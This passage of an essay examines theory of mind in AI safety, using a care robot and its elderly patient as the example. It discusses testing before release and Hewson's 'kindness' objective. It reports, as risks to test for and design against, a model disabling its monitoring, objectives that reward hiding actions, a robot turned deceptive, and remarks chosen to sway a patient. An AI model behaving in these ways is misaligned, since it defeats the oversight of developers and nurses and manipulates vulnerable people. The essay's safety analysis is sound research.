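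Designers must also be careful about what they classify as delicate. Suppose they include all his beliefs as well as his wishes. When he asks for Panadol, telling him that it is paracetamol helps only by changing what he believes, so the robot gets no credit for telling him, but it does get credit for hiding the packet. An objective meant to protect his mind would then reward the robot for acting in secret. It would be better to treat his basic wishes as delicate but not his beliefs about drugs. The robot would then have a reason to correct his mistake about the Panadol, but still no reason to try to change his feelings about his daughter.

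### Testing before release

Aoshima and Akiyama want developers to include theory of mind in their safety tests, partly because the results affect how to repair a dangerous model. If a model disabled its monitoring only because it had learned that sequence of steps, training it not to repeat them might be enough. But if the model has a lasting internal tendency to work out what its developers know and exploit it, the behaviour could return in other situations, and training on the single case would hide the problem.

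Some researchers set two conditions for a good test of whether a model can infer mental states. The model's knowledge has to differ from the character's in a way that a learned sequence of behaviour can't explain. The model also shouldn't be able to answer from simple cues, such as which object has just moved. Testers should vary the order of the questions because it can affect the answers. Safety training may make a model refuse to answer, so testers can ask which interpretation is more plausible instead of demanding a verdict.

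Their own tests use written stories, and they leave interactive tests to future work. A suitable model from psychology is the *director task*, in which a person follows instructions from a partner who sees the scene from another side. A version for the care robot could place three boxes of tablets on a table, with a vase hiding the smallest from the man. If he asks for "the small one", the robot should bring the smaller of the two he can see.

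It is less clear what a manufacturer should do with the score. A low score is a good reason not to let the robot judge whether a request for medicine is informed, but a high score isn't a reason to release it, because the same skill could help it find the remark that persuades a patient who has refused something. Manufacturers therefore need to combine theory-of-mind tests, which address misreading directly, with tests of how the robot responds to refusals, repeated over weeks of simulated evenings. Mirsky and colleagues recommend testing whether a system's model of people helps it recover from misunderstandings over time and with different partners. They add that simulated partners can expose failures but can't show how real people would respond.

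A robot that keeps learning after its release soon differs from the one that passed the tests. The manufacturer could repeat the tests using copies of what robots have learned over months with patients. Aoshima and Akiyama argue for testing, but they don't show that systems that pass are safer to use.

### Better models of people, or worse ones

These safeguards mostly don't specify how well a system should understand people. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) argues for improving that understanding and adding a motive to use it well. Training on human approval teaches a model to behave as people like, but in Hewson's view it doesn't teach the model why such behaviour matters, so the model may fail in unfamiliar situations. A system is unlikely to understand that people have values if it doesn't understand that they have thoughts.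 Hewson also accepts that a system with other goals could use theory of mind against us, which is why the proposal includes kindness.

Kindness here means choosing actions that maximise

the sum, over every person j the system knows, of E[R_j(now) + γ × R_j(next step) + γ² × R_j(the step after) + …]

where R_j is what person j gains at each step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number that sets how much later gains count. In a conversation, the model would swap the names on the messages so that it takes the other person's place. It would then predict that person's reply and the reward they would receive, and learn from this prediction.

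The proposal directly addresses misreading, and its motive is meant to prevent the other two problems. But the objective doesn't specify which wishes count if a person changes. If it counts the man's approval as he gives it each evening, the kind robot also chooses the remarks, so it would also need something like a path-specific objective. The method assumes that people's rewards resemble the model's own, which is doubtful when the person gets dizzy and the robot doesn't. Hewson also expects the approach to make a model follow prompts less closely, which could make overriding more likely unless somebody adds new guardrails.

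Hewson acknowledges that the proposal has no experimental support or proof of safety, doesn't work with existing model architectures, and doesn't yet explain how to infer other people's rewards. Hewson also admits that the ability to simulate people's thoughts could be used to manipulate them, but considers this ability essential for empathy.

The best argument for restricting a system's ability to model mental states is that predictions it can't make can't be misused, whatever its goals. Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a deceptive one by changing a single line of code, and its predictions about the player worked equally well for helping and deceiving. Better theory of mind may itself also encourage deception. Mirsky and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and others in which theory-of-mind training led honest young children to lie.

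However, a robot with a poor understanding of people will misread them more often and can still learn by trial and error which remarks work. A manufacturer that builds its robot on a general language model also inherits much of that model's understanding of people, whether or not it wants to.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if designers decide separately what a system may represent about each person. The care robot needs to know which drugs the man thinks are different. It doesn't need the nurse's shift pattern, and it could work without a ranking of remarks by their effect on him. Designers could stop it from storing either from one day to the next. But the nurse needs the history of the robot's remarks to discover that they have been changing his mind. The manufacturer could keep that history in a log that she can read but that is closed to the part of the robot that chooses its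 remarks.
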